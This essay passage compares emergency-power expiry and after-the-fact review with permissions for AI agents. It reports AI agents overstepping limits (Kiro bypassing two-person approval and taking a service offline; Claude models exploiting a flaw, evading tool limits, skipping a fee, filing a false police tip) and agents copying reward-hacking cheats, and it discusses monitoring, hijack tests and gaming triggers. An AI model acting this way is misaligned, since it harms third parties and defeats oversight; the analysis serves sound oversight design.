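| National Emergencies Act, 1976 | The president's renewal each year | A majority of both houses |
| The same act after *Chadha* | The president's renewal each year | Two thirds of both houses |
| *ARTICLE ONE Act* | Approval by Congress after 30 days, then yearly | Either house withholding approval |
| Section 702 | A new law before each deadline | Either house withholding approval |
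| Ackerman's proposal | A majority, then 60%, 70% and 80% | Eventually, just over 20% of the votes |

A rule that requires larger majorities for renewal as time passes could let a small minority end measures that are still necessary, or demand favors for its votes. Elapsed time is also only a rough guide to danger, since an epidemic can be worse in its eighth month than in its first. The rule is weakest in the early weeks, when frightened legislators are most likely to approve too much.

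Evasion is probably the more serious problem. A government that can't get 70% for an extension may declare a new emergency and start again with a simple majority, unless the law forbids it, as Roy's bill would. It could also put the same powers into an ordinary statute, which needs only a simple majority and doesn't expire, so the higher threshold for extensions may encourage governments to make the powers permanent. In the United States, if Ackerman's scheme were only a statute, a later Congress could repeal it.

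Three Weimar votes to keep Brüning's decrees would have satisfied a simple majority, but none would have reached 60%. In December 1930, about 53% of the votes went against repeal. In October 1931, the figures were 59% for the June decree and 55% for the new one. Ackerman's rule could therefore have ended rule by decree within months, though it would also have left a deadlocked country without the measures its government was relying on. A high threshold offers little protection when voters are coerced, so the rule would not have stopped the Enabling Act, which passed under Nazi threats with 83% of the votes.

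A company can borrow the idea by requiring a more senior person to approve each renewal. A team leader could approve the first renewal of an agent's permission to wipe disks, the head of security the second, and someone outside the department the third. This suits a permission that the company expects to need only briefly. If an agent has isolated servers accurately for two years, making each renewal harder would penalize good performance, and the company would do better to decide openly whether isolation should become an ordinary part of the agent's work.

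### When an AI permission should expire

Governments mostly set emergency powers to expire on a fixed date, which is simple to check. But elapsed time is a poor measure of how much an AI agent has done. In 90 days, an agent that acts a thousand times a day takes 90,000 actions, while one that responds to rare intrusions may take none, so its reviewer has no record to judge.

A limit on the number of uses ties the review to activity. The company could authorize twenty isolations and then require a renewal, with all twenty cases in front of the person deciding. Twenty is enough to reveal a bad rule but too few to prove a good one. If an agent has a true error rate of p and its errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n uses is:

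(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of completing twenty isolations without an error. After twenty clean uses, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes around 300 clean uses. Early renewals should therefore grant little, and later ones can grant more as the record of clean uses grows. Like the daily cap, a use limit needs a reserve in case staged break-ins exhaust it.

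A permission can also expire because something has changed. Twenty clean isolations by one model are weak evidence of how its replacement will perform. The November 2026 proposal *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* ties an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. Each piece of evidence must still be valid and apply to the current situation. If the agent's model, tools or instructions change, the system reviews only the evidence that depended on them and reduces the agent's authority if the remaining evidence no longer supports it. New evidence can restore the authority, up to a ceiling that a person has set.

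An agent can lose its authority without changing. A trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets, for example, may lose its authority to trade alone when prices become erratic. The proposal also covers agents that learn on the job by rewriting their own instructions, memory or skills, since a test of the earlier version may not apply to the later one. The history of the National Emergencies Act shows that a change elsewhere can matter just as much. *Chadha* left the wording of the president's power to renew unchanged but removed the check that had made that power acceptable.

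An approval may also be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. The proposal gives each state of the agent's authority a version number, called an epoch. In its example, the agent gets approval for an order in epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. A checkpoint in front of the broker rejects the order, and the agent has to apply again under the new limit.

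The evidence for this design consists of scenario tests with a simulated broker, so nobody knows how it would work in a large company. The design also depends on a list of what each piece of evidence assumes, so a change that nobody thought to list won't trigger anything. A calendar expiry date is a useful backstop for those omissions. Asking a person to reapprove the agent after every small software update would soon cause the approval fatigue described earlier. Automated tests could handle minor updates, and a person could decide whether to renew approval when the company replaces the model or gives the agent a new tool.

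### A permission that ends at midnight

Suppose the company gives its server agent a 90-day permission to isolate machines, which expires at midnight on March 31. The engineer who asked for the permission leaves in February, and the expiry reminder goes to her old address.

With automatic renewal, the permission renews on March 31 without a review. In June the company replaces the agent's model, and the new one mistakes ordinary maintenance for intrusions more often. The permission renews three more times that year without anyone examining the change. If the agent isolates machines 50 times a year and its precision has fallen from 99% to 90%, it cuts off four or five more healthy machines a year than before. That costs around $900 if they are test servers at $200 each, and about $8,000 if they are order servers at $1,800 each.

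With lapse by default, a missed renewal ends the permission at midnight, and the agent then has to page an engineer before each isolation. The company notices the lapse the next day and decides whether to renew. Suppose the permission comes up for renewal four times a year, and the company misses one renewal in ten and takes a day to notice each miss. The agent then spends an average of 0.4 days a year without the permission. At about 50 intrusions a year, roughly 0.055 would occur during a gap. If each would do $20,000 of damage when nobody responds, the expected loss is about $1,100 a year, or $270 if engineers answer three pages out of four.

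With these invented figures, lapse by default is better when the mistaken isolations are expensive or engineers usually answer. But the figures are based on random attacks. An attacker who knows the expiry date and waits for a missed renewal could do $20,000 of damage in each gap, or $8,000 a year on average if nobody answers. The company should therefore keep the dates confidential and send reminders to a role that someone always fills, not to a named employee. The agent must not be able to renew its own permission, though it can warn people that the date is close.

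Expiry is most dangerous when it falls during an incident. Suppose an attacker gets into five servers at 11:40 p.m. on March 31, and the agent has isolated two of them by midnight, when its permission ends. The other three stay exposed until an engineer responds. If expiry also cancels the agent's earlier actions, the two isolated servers reconnect and the attacker regains access to them.

Section 702 is a partial model, because orders issued before the lapse stay in force until their own expiry dates. Under the same rule, the two isolations would last their full four hours even though the permission had ended. The company could add a short extension for incidents that began before midnight, so that the agent could keep isolating servers, within its usual limits, while it pages people.

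An extension like this is easy to abuse. An agent could keep its power by reporting an incident at 11:59 p.m. or never declaring one finished. A separate system should confirm that the incident is real, only a person should be able to extend the time again, and the extension should be much shorter than the original permission. Section 702 doesn't meet the last condition, because the court approved a full year of surveillance about a month before the April deadline and collection could continue for nine months after the law lapsed. For the server agent, an eight-hour extension would last until the staff arrive.

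## How exceptional permission becomes routine

Every 90 days, a company renews its server agent's permission to isolate machines. After two years, the agent may be isolating them daily instead of monthly. Exceptional permission can become routine in three ways. The agent may use the same permission more often. The company may widen the scope, for example by letting the agent reset passwords too. Or the standard of evidence may fall, so that a few failed logins now count as evidence of an attacker.

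A trigger may be used more often only because there are more attacks, in which case nothing has gone wrong. Widening its scope usually leaves a record, because somebody has to edit the permission. A lower threshold for using it is the hardest change to notice, because the wording stays the same while people or agents apply it to weaker cases.

### O-rings and the space shuttle

The best-known study of declining standards concerns the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts, because an O-ring, a rubber seal in a booster rocket, failed. A 1996 book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan popularized the term "normalization of deviance" for the way departures from safety rules become ingrained in an organization, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

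Vaughan's own account is more unsettling because the engineers mostly followed the rules. Vaughan (2024) explains in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* that they expected no O-ring damage in flight. In 1981 they found some, judged it acceptable, and thought they had fixed the cause because the next flight showed no damage. That decision became a precedent, and over the following years they accepted more and more damage, relying on tests showing that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed.

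Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. The warnings were ambiguous. A clean flight often followed a damaged one, unusual damage looked like a freak event, and frequent damage came to look normal. NASA also had a schedule to keep. It stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to study a problem thoroughly when the shuttle seemed to tolerate it. Senior reviewers knew about the damage but depended on the project engineers' analysis of it. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the organization's structure hid how serious the problem was, even though nobody concealed it.

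The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their data were inconsistent, and NASA managers challenged the engineers. Four Thiokol managers then overruled the engineers and recommended launching.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, describes a similar drift in the shuttle's main engines. Cracks appeared in turbine blades. Aviation regulators count a crack as a failure, but NASA began to count only a broken blade, and by that definition no engine had failed.

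Feynman also objected to treating past success as proof of safety. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, so the record was very weak evidence against their estimate.

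Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies face the same pressures. One of their historical cases is an automated system whose scope widened. Boeing designed MCAS, a program that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, to act only in the rare event that the nose pitched steeply upward. During development, the company expanded the program's authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data then led to crashes in 2018 and 2019.

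Barkett and colleagues chose well-documented disasters, so their cases can't show how often drift leads to disaster. Vaughan describes a contrasting case, American air traffic controllers, who also adapt standard procedures to local conditions but have kept the system safe. Disagreement is part of their daily work, and since the 1990s they have had a legal right to a say in new equipment and procedures.

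### Emergency powers in the United States

Economic sanctions clearly show how the threshold for using emergency powers can fall. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president impose sanctions after finding an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Congress passed the act to limit the use of an older law. But Goitein told the Senate in 2024 that presidents treated it almost from the start as a standard tool of foreign policy, whether or not a threat was extraordinary. As a result, nearly all the national emergencies in her count concern sanctions.

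In 2015 President Obama declared the situation in Venezuela an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American national security and foreign policy. After Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reacted strongly, American officials said it was not such a threat. Ben Rhodes, the deputy national security adviser, said the government simply had "a framework for how we formalize these executive orders".

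Congress has accepted this practice for decades and, Goitein thinks, has arguably ratified it, so the practice may do little harm as sanctions policy. But a finding that officials don't believe no longer distinguishes emergencies from other situations. A server agent would satisfy its rule in the same way if it wrote "intrusion detected" in the log before every isolation, whatever it had seen.

Successive presidents widened the scope of the emergency that George W. Bush declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Bush later used it to call up reservists for the Iraq War. Obama used it to expand a naval base in Bahrain, which presumably supported military operations that followed the attacks, after Congress had provided the money but withheld authorization. In 2017 Trump used it to address a chronic shortage of Air Force pilots that had nothing to do with the attacks. Presidents can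 renew an emergency every year on their own, so an old one is always available, and using it spares them from justifying a new one.

Student loan relief during the COVID-19 emergency expanded in steps. President Trump paused payments in March 2020, Congress approved the pause, and both Trump and President Biden extended it. In August 2022 Biden announced that he would cancel up to $20,000 per borrower, which would have made temporary relief permanent, but the Supreme Court struck the plan down.

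Trump's 2019 border emergency lowered the standard for what counts as a crisis. Illegal crossings had fallen from 1.64 million in 2000 to about 397,000 in 2018, close to a 40-year low. Trump said, "I didn't need to do this," explaining that he wanted to build the wall faster.

Emergency orders unrelated to sanctions became far more frequent in 2025. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued roughly as many as any predecessor had issued in four or eight years, according to Diamond. At that rate, he would issue about six and a half times as many as the average for a presidential term this century. The pace was similar to the surge at the start of the pandemic in his first term, but there was no comparable crisis in 2025.

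The count covers executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies". It leaves out National Guard deployments and agencies' own use of emergency powers, so Diamond considers it an underestimate. But it also includes follow-up orders, so it doesn't measure how many separate emergencies Trump declared.

Goitein's testimony is strong evidence that this kind of drift isn't inevitable. She lists only nine emergencies since 1979 that presidents used for purposes other than sanctions, and all but the border emergency followed a sudden event such as a hurricane, an attack or an epidemic. Nearly 70% of the powers that a declaration makes available had never been used. Some of those probably suit crises that never occurred, but presidents could have used many of the others.

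Goitein wrote before 2025, and the jump in the use of emergency powers since then suggests that restraint depended on who was president, much as it did in Weimar Germany under Ebert and Hindenburg. The engineers Vaughan studied came to accept more risk over several years, but a new president can abandon restraint in a month. An operator faces a similar problem when a new AI model inherits permissions that the old one used sparingly.

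### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Permissions for AI agents have spread faster. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic. Rules that allow any shell command account for 5%, Anthropic reports, and rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which are nearly as broad, account for another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

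The growth doesn't necessarily mean users were becoming more permissive. An allow rule stays in a user's settings until somebody deletes it, so the share of users with a rule can rise even if people write new ones at a steady rate. Data on deletions would be more informative, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

Anthropic also changed the default. It released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview, aimed mainly at people who were already skipping permission checks. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. On August 14 auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscription plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode. On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

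The standard of comparison also changed. By August, Anthropic was asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. This is a lower standard than matching a careful reviewer, but a more realistic one, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused few dangerous commands.

By then Anthropic also had results from outside testers. Apollo Research planted attacks in records of coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The classifier's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% on a collection that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent through material it read, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection came from the models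 rather than auto mode.

The change also suited Anthropic commercially. Among business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. NASA's schedule is a reminder to examine safety evidence closely when the organization gains from a favorable result, though that gain doesn't make the evidence wrong.

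The scope of a permission can widen without anyone deciding that it should. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies 695 reported incidents. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug and inherited the elevated access that Amazon had given an engineer for the engineer's own work. No one made a new decision about what access the agent needed. The agent bypassed the two-person approval required for changes to live systems and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

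### Agents that learn from an accepted cheat

Agents can make one another more likely to break rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

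When agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labeled as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Among agents running gpt-4.1, the share that cheated rose from 9% to 86% when the record contained a single accepted cheat.

Some agents cheated without an example to copy. When Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of them cheated. When agents weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

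Catching the cheat only partly prevented copying. A note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though that cheat was nearly always labeled as rejected.

The behavior also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate of cheating was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where no code carried a label, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

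Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. If so, one accepted cheat would have set a precedent as NASA's 1981 decision did, but in minutes rather than years. However, agents can also learn from the record how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which better explains why so many copied rejected cheats. Both explanations may be partly right.

The experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was a complete exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Nobody has tested whether server agents would copy an isolation that another agent made on weak evidence. Still, if agents read one another's logs, a company would be wise to move entries about improper actions to a record that only reviewers can see, and to continue the work with fresh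 agents.

### Reliability or habit

Wider permission can be a sensible response to experience. If an agent has worked well for a long time, asking a person to approve its every step takes time and may catch few mistakes. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users become significantly less willing to grant an agent permissions after it makes an error.

Experience with Claude Code suggests the same. New users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions, and experienced users approve more this way, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an Anthropic study. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. They may be watching for trouble instead of checking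 every step. But The Decoder describes the rise in interruptions as small.

Some users also keep manual approval for the actions that worry them. In Vorwerck's account, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro does all his coding in auto mode but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code himself before they go out. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so they may be more careful than most.

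Habit could produce much of the same record. Approval fatigue and trust both grow with experience, and a user who has stopped reading prompts won't notice the mistakes that should reduce trust. A few hundred uneventful commands reveal little about rare disasters, though a broad allow rule written after them may feel like a judgment based on experience.

Exceptional permission probably becomes routine through both evidence and habit. The August change to Claude Code looks more like a response to evidence, because Anthropic first tested the classifier against human reviewers. Users' allow rules look more like habit, because many of them permit almost anything and a user's own sessions provide little evidence about rare harm.

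### Telling them apart

Motives are hard to observe, but an outsider can check whether evidence about errors came before each expansion of the permission and whether anyone has ever narrowed it.

| What widened | Evidence beforehand | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the 2001 emergency | No new finding of an emergency for each use | None; presidents keep renewing it |
| Users' allow rules in Claude Code | Each user's own sessions | Auto mode suspends the broadest, which return in other modes |
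| Auto mode as the default in Claude Code | Published error rates and a comparison with human reviewers | Anthropic added actions that auto mode never approves |
| Auto mode as the default in other Claude apps | Published figures for Claude Code only | Too recent to judge |

Evidence for widening a permission has to cover the new uses. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, which is reasonable, but errors in other apps may be harder to undo than errors in code. For example, nobody can reliably take back a sent email. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring fresh safety evidence for each new generation of systems.

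Narrowing an agent's permission is informative because habit mostly pushes toward expanding it. If an agent's error rate rises and its permission stays the same, the company probably isn't using the error rate to set the permission. A company that never narrows permission might just have a very reliable agent, so this test works only where errors have occurred. The company can create such cases by staging false alarms and checking whether a bad result changes the permission.

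An increase in use should be compared with any change in the danger. If an agent isolates servers twice as often while confirmed intrusions also double, it may be working as intended. If confirmed intrusions stay level, either the threshold for isolating a server has dropped or the detector has become worse. Someone other than the agent must count the confirmed intrusions, or the count will rise along with the isolations.

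The company can test directly whether the bar has fallen by giving an independent reviewer 20 cases from the agent's first months and 20 recent ones, in random order and without dates. The reviewer applies the trigger's original wording to each. Suppose 18 of the early cases meet it but only 11 of the recent ones do. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time, so the bar has probably fallen. The reviewer needs the raw evidence, or the check will have the same weakness as NASA's reviews.

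## Whether review after the act constrains it

Suppose a reviewer finds that nine of the server agent's last 20 isolations did not meet its rule. The company can undo the mistakes by reconnecting the machines, try to deter new ones by penalizing somebody for them, or correct the cause by rewriting the rule or retraining the agent. Any of these can happen without the others. If an isolation expired after four hours, there is nothing to undo a month later, but the reviewer can still correct the rule. A company can also reconnect a machine every morning without ever asking why the agent cut it off.

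Review can also end in ratification, which removes the constraint on that act altogether.

### What ratification does

Ratification comes from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Suppose an employee who may spend $500 orders a $2,000 machine in the company's name, and the seller has no reason to think the employee may spend that much. The company can refuse the order, or ratify it and owe the seller $2,000.

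The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, limits this power in several ways:

- A company that ratifies without knowing the important facts can generally back out later.
- It can't ratify the part of a transaction it likes and reject the rest.
- It can't ratify after circumstances have changed so much that holding the other party to the deal would be unfair.
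- It can't take away rights that a third party acquired in the meantime.

The company can ratify the act without saying anything. If it learns what happened and keeps the machine, a court can treat that as approval.

The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. An AI agent's act therefore counts as its operator's own, so strictly speaking the operator has nothing to ratify. Ratification still matters inside the company, where it determines whether staff treat an overstep as a mistake or as a new permission. Other agents may also treat it as a new permission, as they did in Vaid's experiments when they saw that a cheat had been accepted.

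### Lincoln in 1861

Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter on April 12, 1861, while Congress was out of session. Three days later President Abraham Lincoln called out the militia, which a statute allowed, and summoned Congress to meet on July 4. In the 80 days before it met, he also enlarged the regular army and navy, called for three-year volunteers, blockaded Southern ports and let the army detain people without bringing them before a judge. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and maintain a navy, and many lawyers thought only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge examine a detention.

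Lincoln told Congress in July that he had acted out of public necessity, "whether strictly legal or not", and trusted it to ratify what he had done. On August 6, in a section added to a bill on soldiers' pay, Congress approved his orders about the army, navy, militia and volunteers as if it had authorized them beforehand.

In 1861, Congress never took a final vote on a resolution to approve President Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, and the detentions continued. Chief Justice Roger Taney had ruled in May that the president had no power to suspend it, but the army held John Merryman, the prisoner in that case, for weeks afterward. Congress didn't pass a law on suspension until March 1863. Its inaction in 1861 had the same practical effect as approval, because the suspension stayed in force unless somebody stopped it.

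The owners of ships seized in the blockade did get a hearing in the *Prize Cases* (1863), where the Supreme Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four. The majority thought the president had the power to impose it, and added that Congress's approval would have corrected any legal defect. The dissenters replied that Congress could not make a seizure lawful after the fact. Their rule resembles the protection agency law gives to third parties.

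Congress's review therefore undid nothing. The prospect of review may have restrained Lincoln, since he told Congress he believed he had done nothing that it couldn't itself have authorized. But Lincoln decided what fell within that limit, and he also chose when Congress would meet.

### Why reviewers approve what is already done

Congress faced a different choice in July 1861 than it would have faced in April, because tens of thousands of volunteers were already in camp. The Union then lost the first battle of Bull Run 16 days before the vote. Refusing to ratify could have meant sending an army home in the middle of a war.

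The same thing happens with small decisions. Let V be what an act is worth to the reviewer, K its cost, and R the cost of reversing it. A reviewer who decides beforehand should approve the act if V > K. Once it is done, reversing it recovers K but costs R, so the reviewer should keep it if:

V > K − R

Suppose the purchasing agent pays $4,900 for equipment that is worth only $4,000 to the company. The company would have refused if the agent had asked first. But the supplier charges $1,200 for returns, so sending the equipment back would recover only $3,700, and the company does better to keep it. An agent can therefore get purchases approved that the company would have refused, even when the reviewer makes no error, as long as returning them costs enough.

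Reviewers also make errors. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated the same medical decision as better when the patient happened to do well. A reviewer who knows that an unauthorized shutdown stopped an attack will probably be lenient about the weak evidence for the shutdown. Hiding the outcome until the reviewer has judged the evidence would help. Reviewers also sometimes face personal risk if they reverse an action, as when the Reichstag's deputies risked their seats by repealing a decree.

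President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in April 1952 shows how much depends on R. Truman told Congress about it the next day, and Congress neither approved nor disapproved. The Supreme Court struck the seizure down eight weeks later, and the companies got their mills back easily because their own managers had gone on running the plants. The reversal led to a strike, but nobody had to rebuild anything.

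### Seven days to get a court order

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires a court order before the government wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize the wiretap first if he or she reasonably concludes that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one. The attorney general must tell a judge of the surveillance court at once and submit a full application as soon as practicable, within seven days at most.

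If the court refuses, or if nobody applies in time, the surveillance has to stop. The government generally can't use what it gathered as evidence in any court or other official proceeding. It also can't use information about Americans in any other way without their consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the attorney general approves.

Silence has the opposite effect here from 1861, because the authority ends unless an order comes in time. The bar on use also deters without a fine, since an official who wiretaps someone on weak grounds risks getting information that is useless in court, which removes much of the reason to do it. But the investigator still knows what was on the tape.

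The deadline has grown from 24 hours in the original law to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Emergency authorizations also became more frequent, at least for a time. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate in March 2003 that he had signed more than 170 since the attacks of September 11, 2001, over three times as many as in the previous 23 years.

The court seldom refuses an application outright, and critics call it a rubber stamp. From 1979 through 2012, it turned down about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications of all kinds. Counting refusals understates its influence, because the government often changes an application after the court's staff object. In 2017, when the federal courts had begun publishing fuller figures, the court changed or refused about 29% of the 1,614 applications it received. It granted 1,147 as submitted, modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26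 entirely. These totals don't show how emergency applications fared.

The court's main weakness is that it usually hears only from the government. Its judges were independent of the FBI but relied on the FBI's account of the facts when they approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications, and the department later conceded that the last two applications had not been justified.

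### The tariffs of 2025

The largest recent test of review after the act concerns tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) describes the case. On February 1, 2025, President Trump declared emergencies, mainly over illegal drugs, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to announce tariffs on imports from Canada, Mexico and China. On April 2 he declared another emergency over the trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10% on goods from almost every trading partner. No president had used the law for tariffs before.

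Importers sued, and the Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in May 2025. An appeals court agreed in August. But the courts paused these rulings while the government appealed, so importers kept paying for almost nine months after they had first won. Courts ordinarily pause rulings this way to avoid reversing course twice if a higher court disagrees, but here the pause also greatly increased the refunds owed.

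On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorize tariffs. The government relied on two words in the act, which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of goods. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that regulating is not usually thought to include taxing, and that Congress grants the power to tax separately and expressly. None of the clause's eight other verbs, such as "investigate" and "prohibit", lets the president raise revenue.

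The six justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress for actions of extraordinary importance. Roberts and two others thought the doctrine ruled the tariffs out, while Justice Kagan and two others found it unnecessary. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, and that Congress would have understood "regulate" that way in 1977, shortly after courts had read similar language to allow import charges.

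In the terms used for agents, the court ruled on the scope of the power but not on the trigger. It didn't decide whether drug smuggling or the trade deficit was an emergency.

Within hours, Trump announced a 10% tariff on most imports under a different statute, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. *Importers Continue to Eye IEEPA Tariff Refunds*, a briefing by the law firm Adams and Reese, reports that Customs stopped collecting the old tariffs on February 24. Customs began collecting the new one the same day. Section 122 is meant for serious balance-of-payments problems and allows a tariff of at most 15%, for at most 150 days unless Congress extends the period.

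The Supreme Court left refunds to the trade court, as Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About…Managing the Aftermath* notes. On March 4 a judge there ordered customs to remove the tariffs from all import records that were not yet final and held that he could order refunds for every importer, including those that had never sued. Steptoe's *Status of IEEPA Tariff Refunds Following US Supreme Court Decision* reports that this order was then suspended while the case continued.

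Refund payments began around May 11. By July 31, customs had completed about $100 billion in refunds, including interest, according to a customs official's court filing cited in Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). Customs had accepted about $128.7 billion for processing. ABC News' *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds* (2026) puts the total owed at $166 billion, so the government had paid roughly 60% a little over five months after the ruling. Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'* reports that customs also delayed the next phase of its refund system to make sure it wouldn't disturb other duties.

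The ruling's three possible effects differed greatly. The ruling has undone a great deal, because money is easy to return and customs had a record of who paid. But the refunds go to importers, and by August only some of the money was reaching consumers, according to CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs struck down* (2026). Interest on the refunds also doesn't bring back customers or suppliers that a business lost in the meantime.

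Review after the act seems to have been a weak deterrent here. The Treasury pays the refunds, the officials who chose the tariffs bear no cost, and the president announced a new tariff the same day. The strongest effect was correction, because no later president can impose tariffs without a fixed rate or end date unless Congress grants that power, and the immediate replacement had a cap and a time limit. The case is also evidence against assuming that reviewers always accept what has already been done. It probably helped that the justices could rule on legality without working out how to return the money.

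### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

Courts could review the tariffs because everyone knew about them. The first problem in reviewing an AI agent is finding the act.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of action its Claude models took on real websites. They ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than in the cybersecurity tests described earlier.

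Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder and wrote in a Philadelphia police form that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general.

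Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their website's records showed it as spam, and it had never reached investigators. The spam filter therefore prevented the harm. The review came too late to save any time a detective might have spent on the tip in July.

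Other cases had effects that are even harder to undo. Claude Mythos 5 used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query the agency's database without paying the fee. An operator could delete the data and pay the fee, but, as with the investigator's memory, it can't be sure of removing every conclusion somebody had already drawn from the data.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It also built a tool that blocked all the described cases in a test, an encouraging but limited result because Anthropic had already found those cases. It moved some evaluations offline, began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment, and is changing how it trains the models.

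An earlier review had also led to a check before the act. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's reviews have achieved most in correcting the system. The disclosure also depended on Anthropic's willingness to publish it. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the report but said it showed the need for independent verification.

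### The chance of catching a bad action

Suppose a company reviews a share r of its agent's actions, chosen at random, and a reviewer who looks at a bad action recognizes it with probability d. The company catches any one bad action with probability rd and misses it with probability 1 − rd. It misses all of n bad actions only if it misses each of them, so the probability of catching at least one is:

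1 − (1 − rd)ⁿ

If the company reviews 1% of actions and the reviewer spots half the bad ones among them, rd is 0.005. The chance of catching at least one of 20 bad actions is then 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. The agent would have to commit 598 bad actions for the company to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

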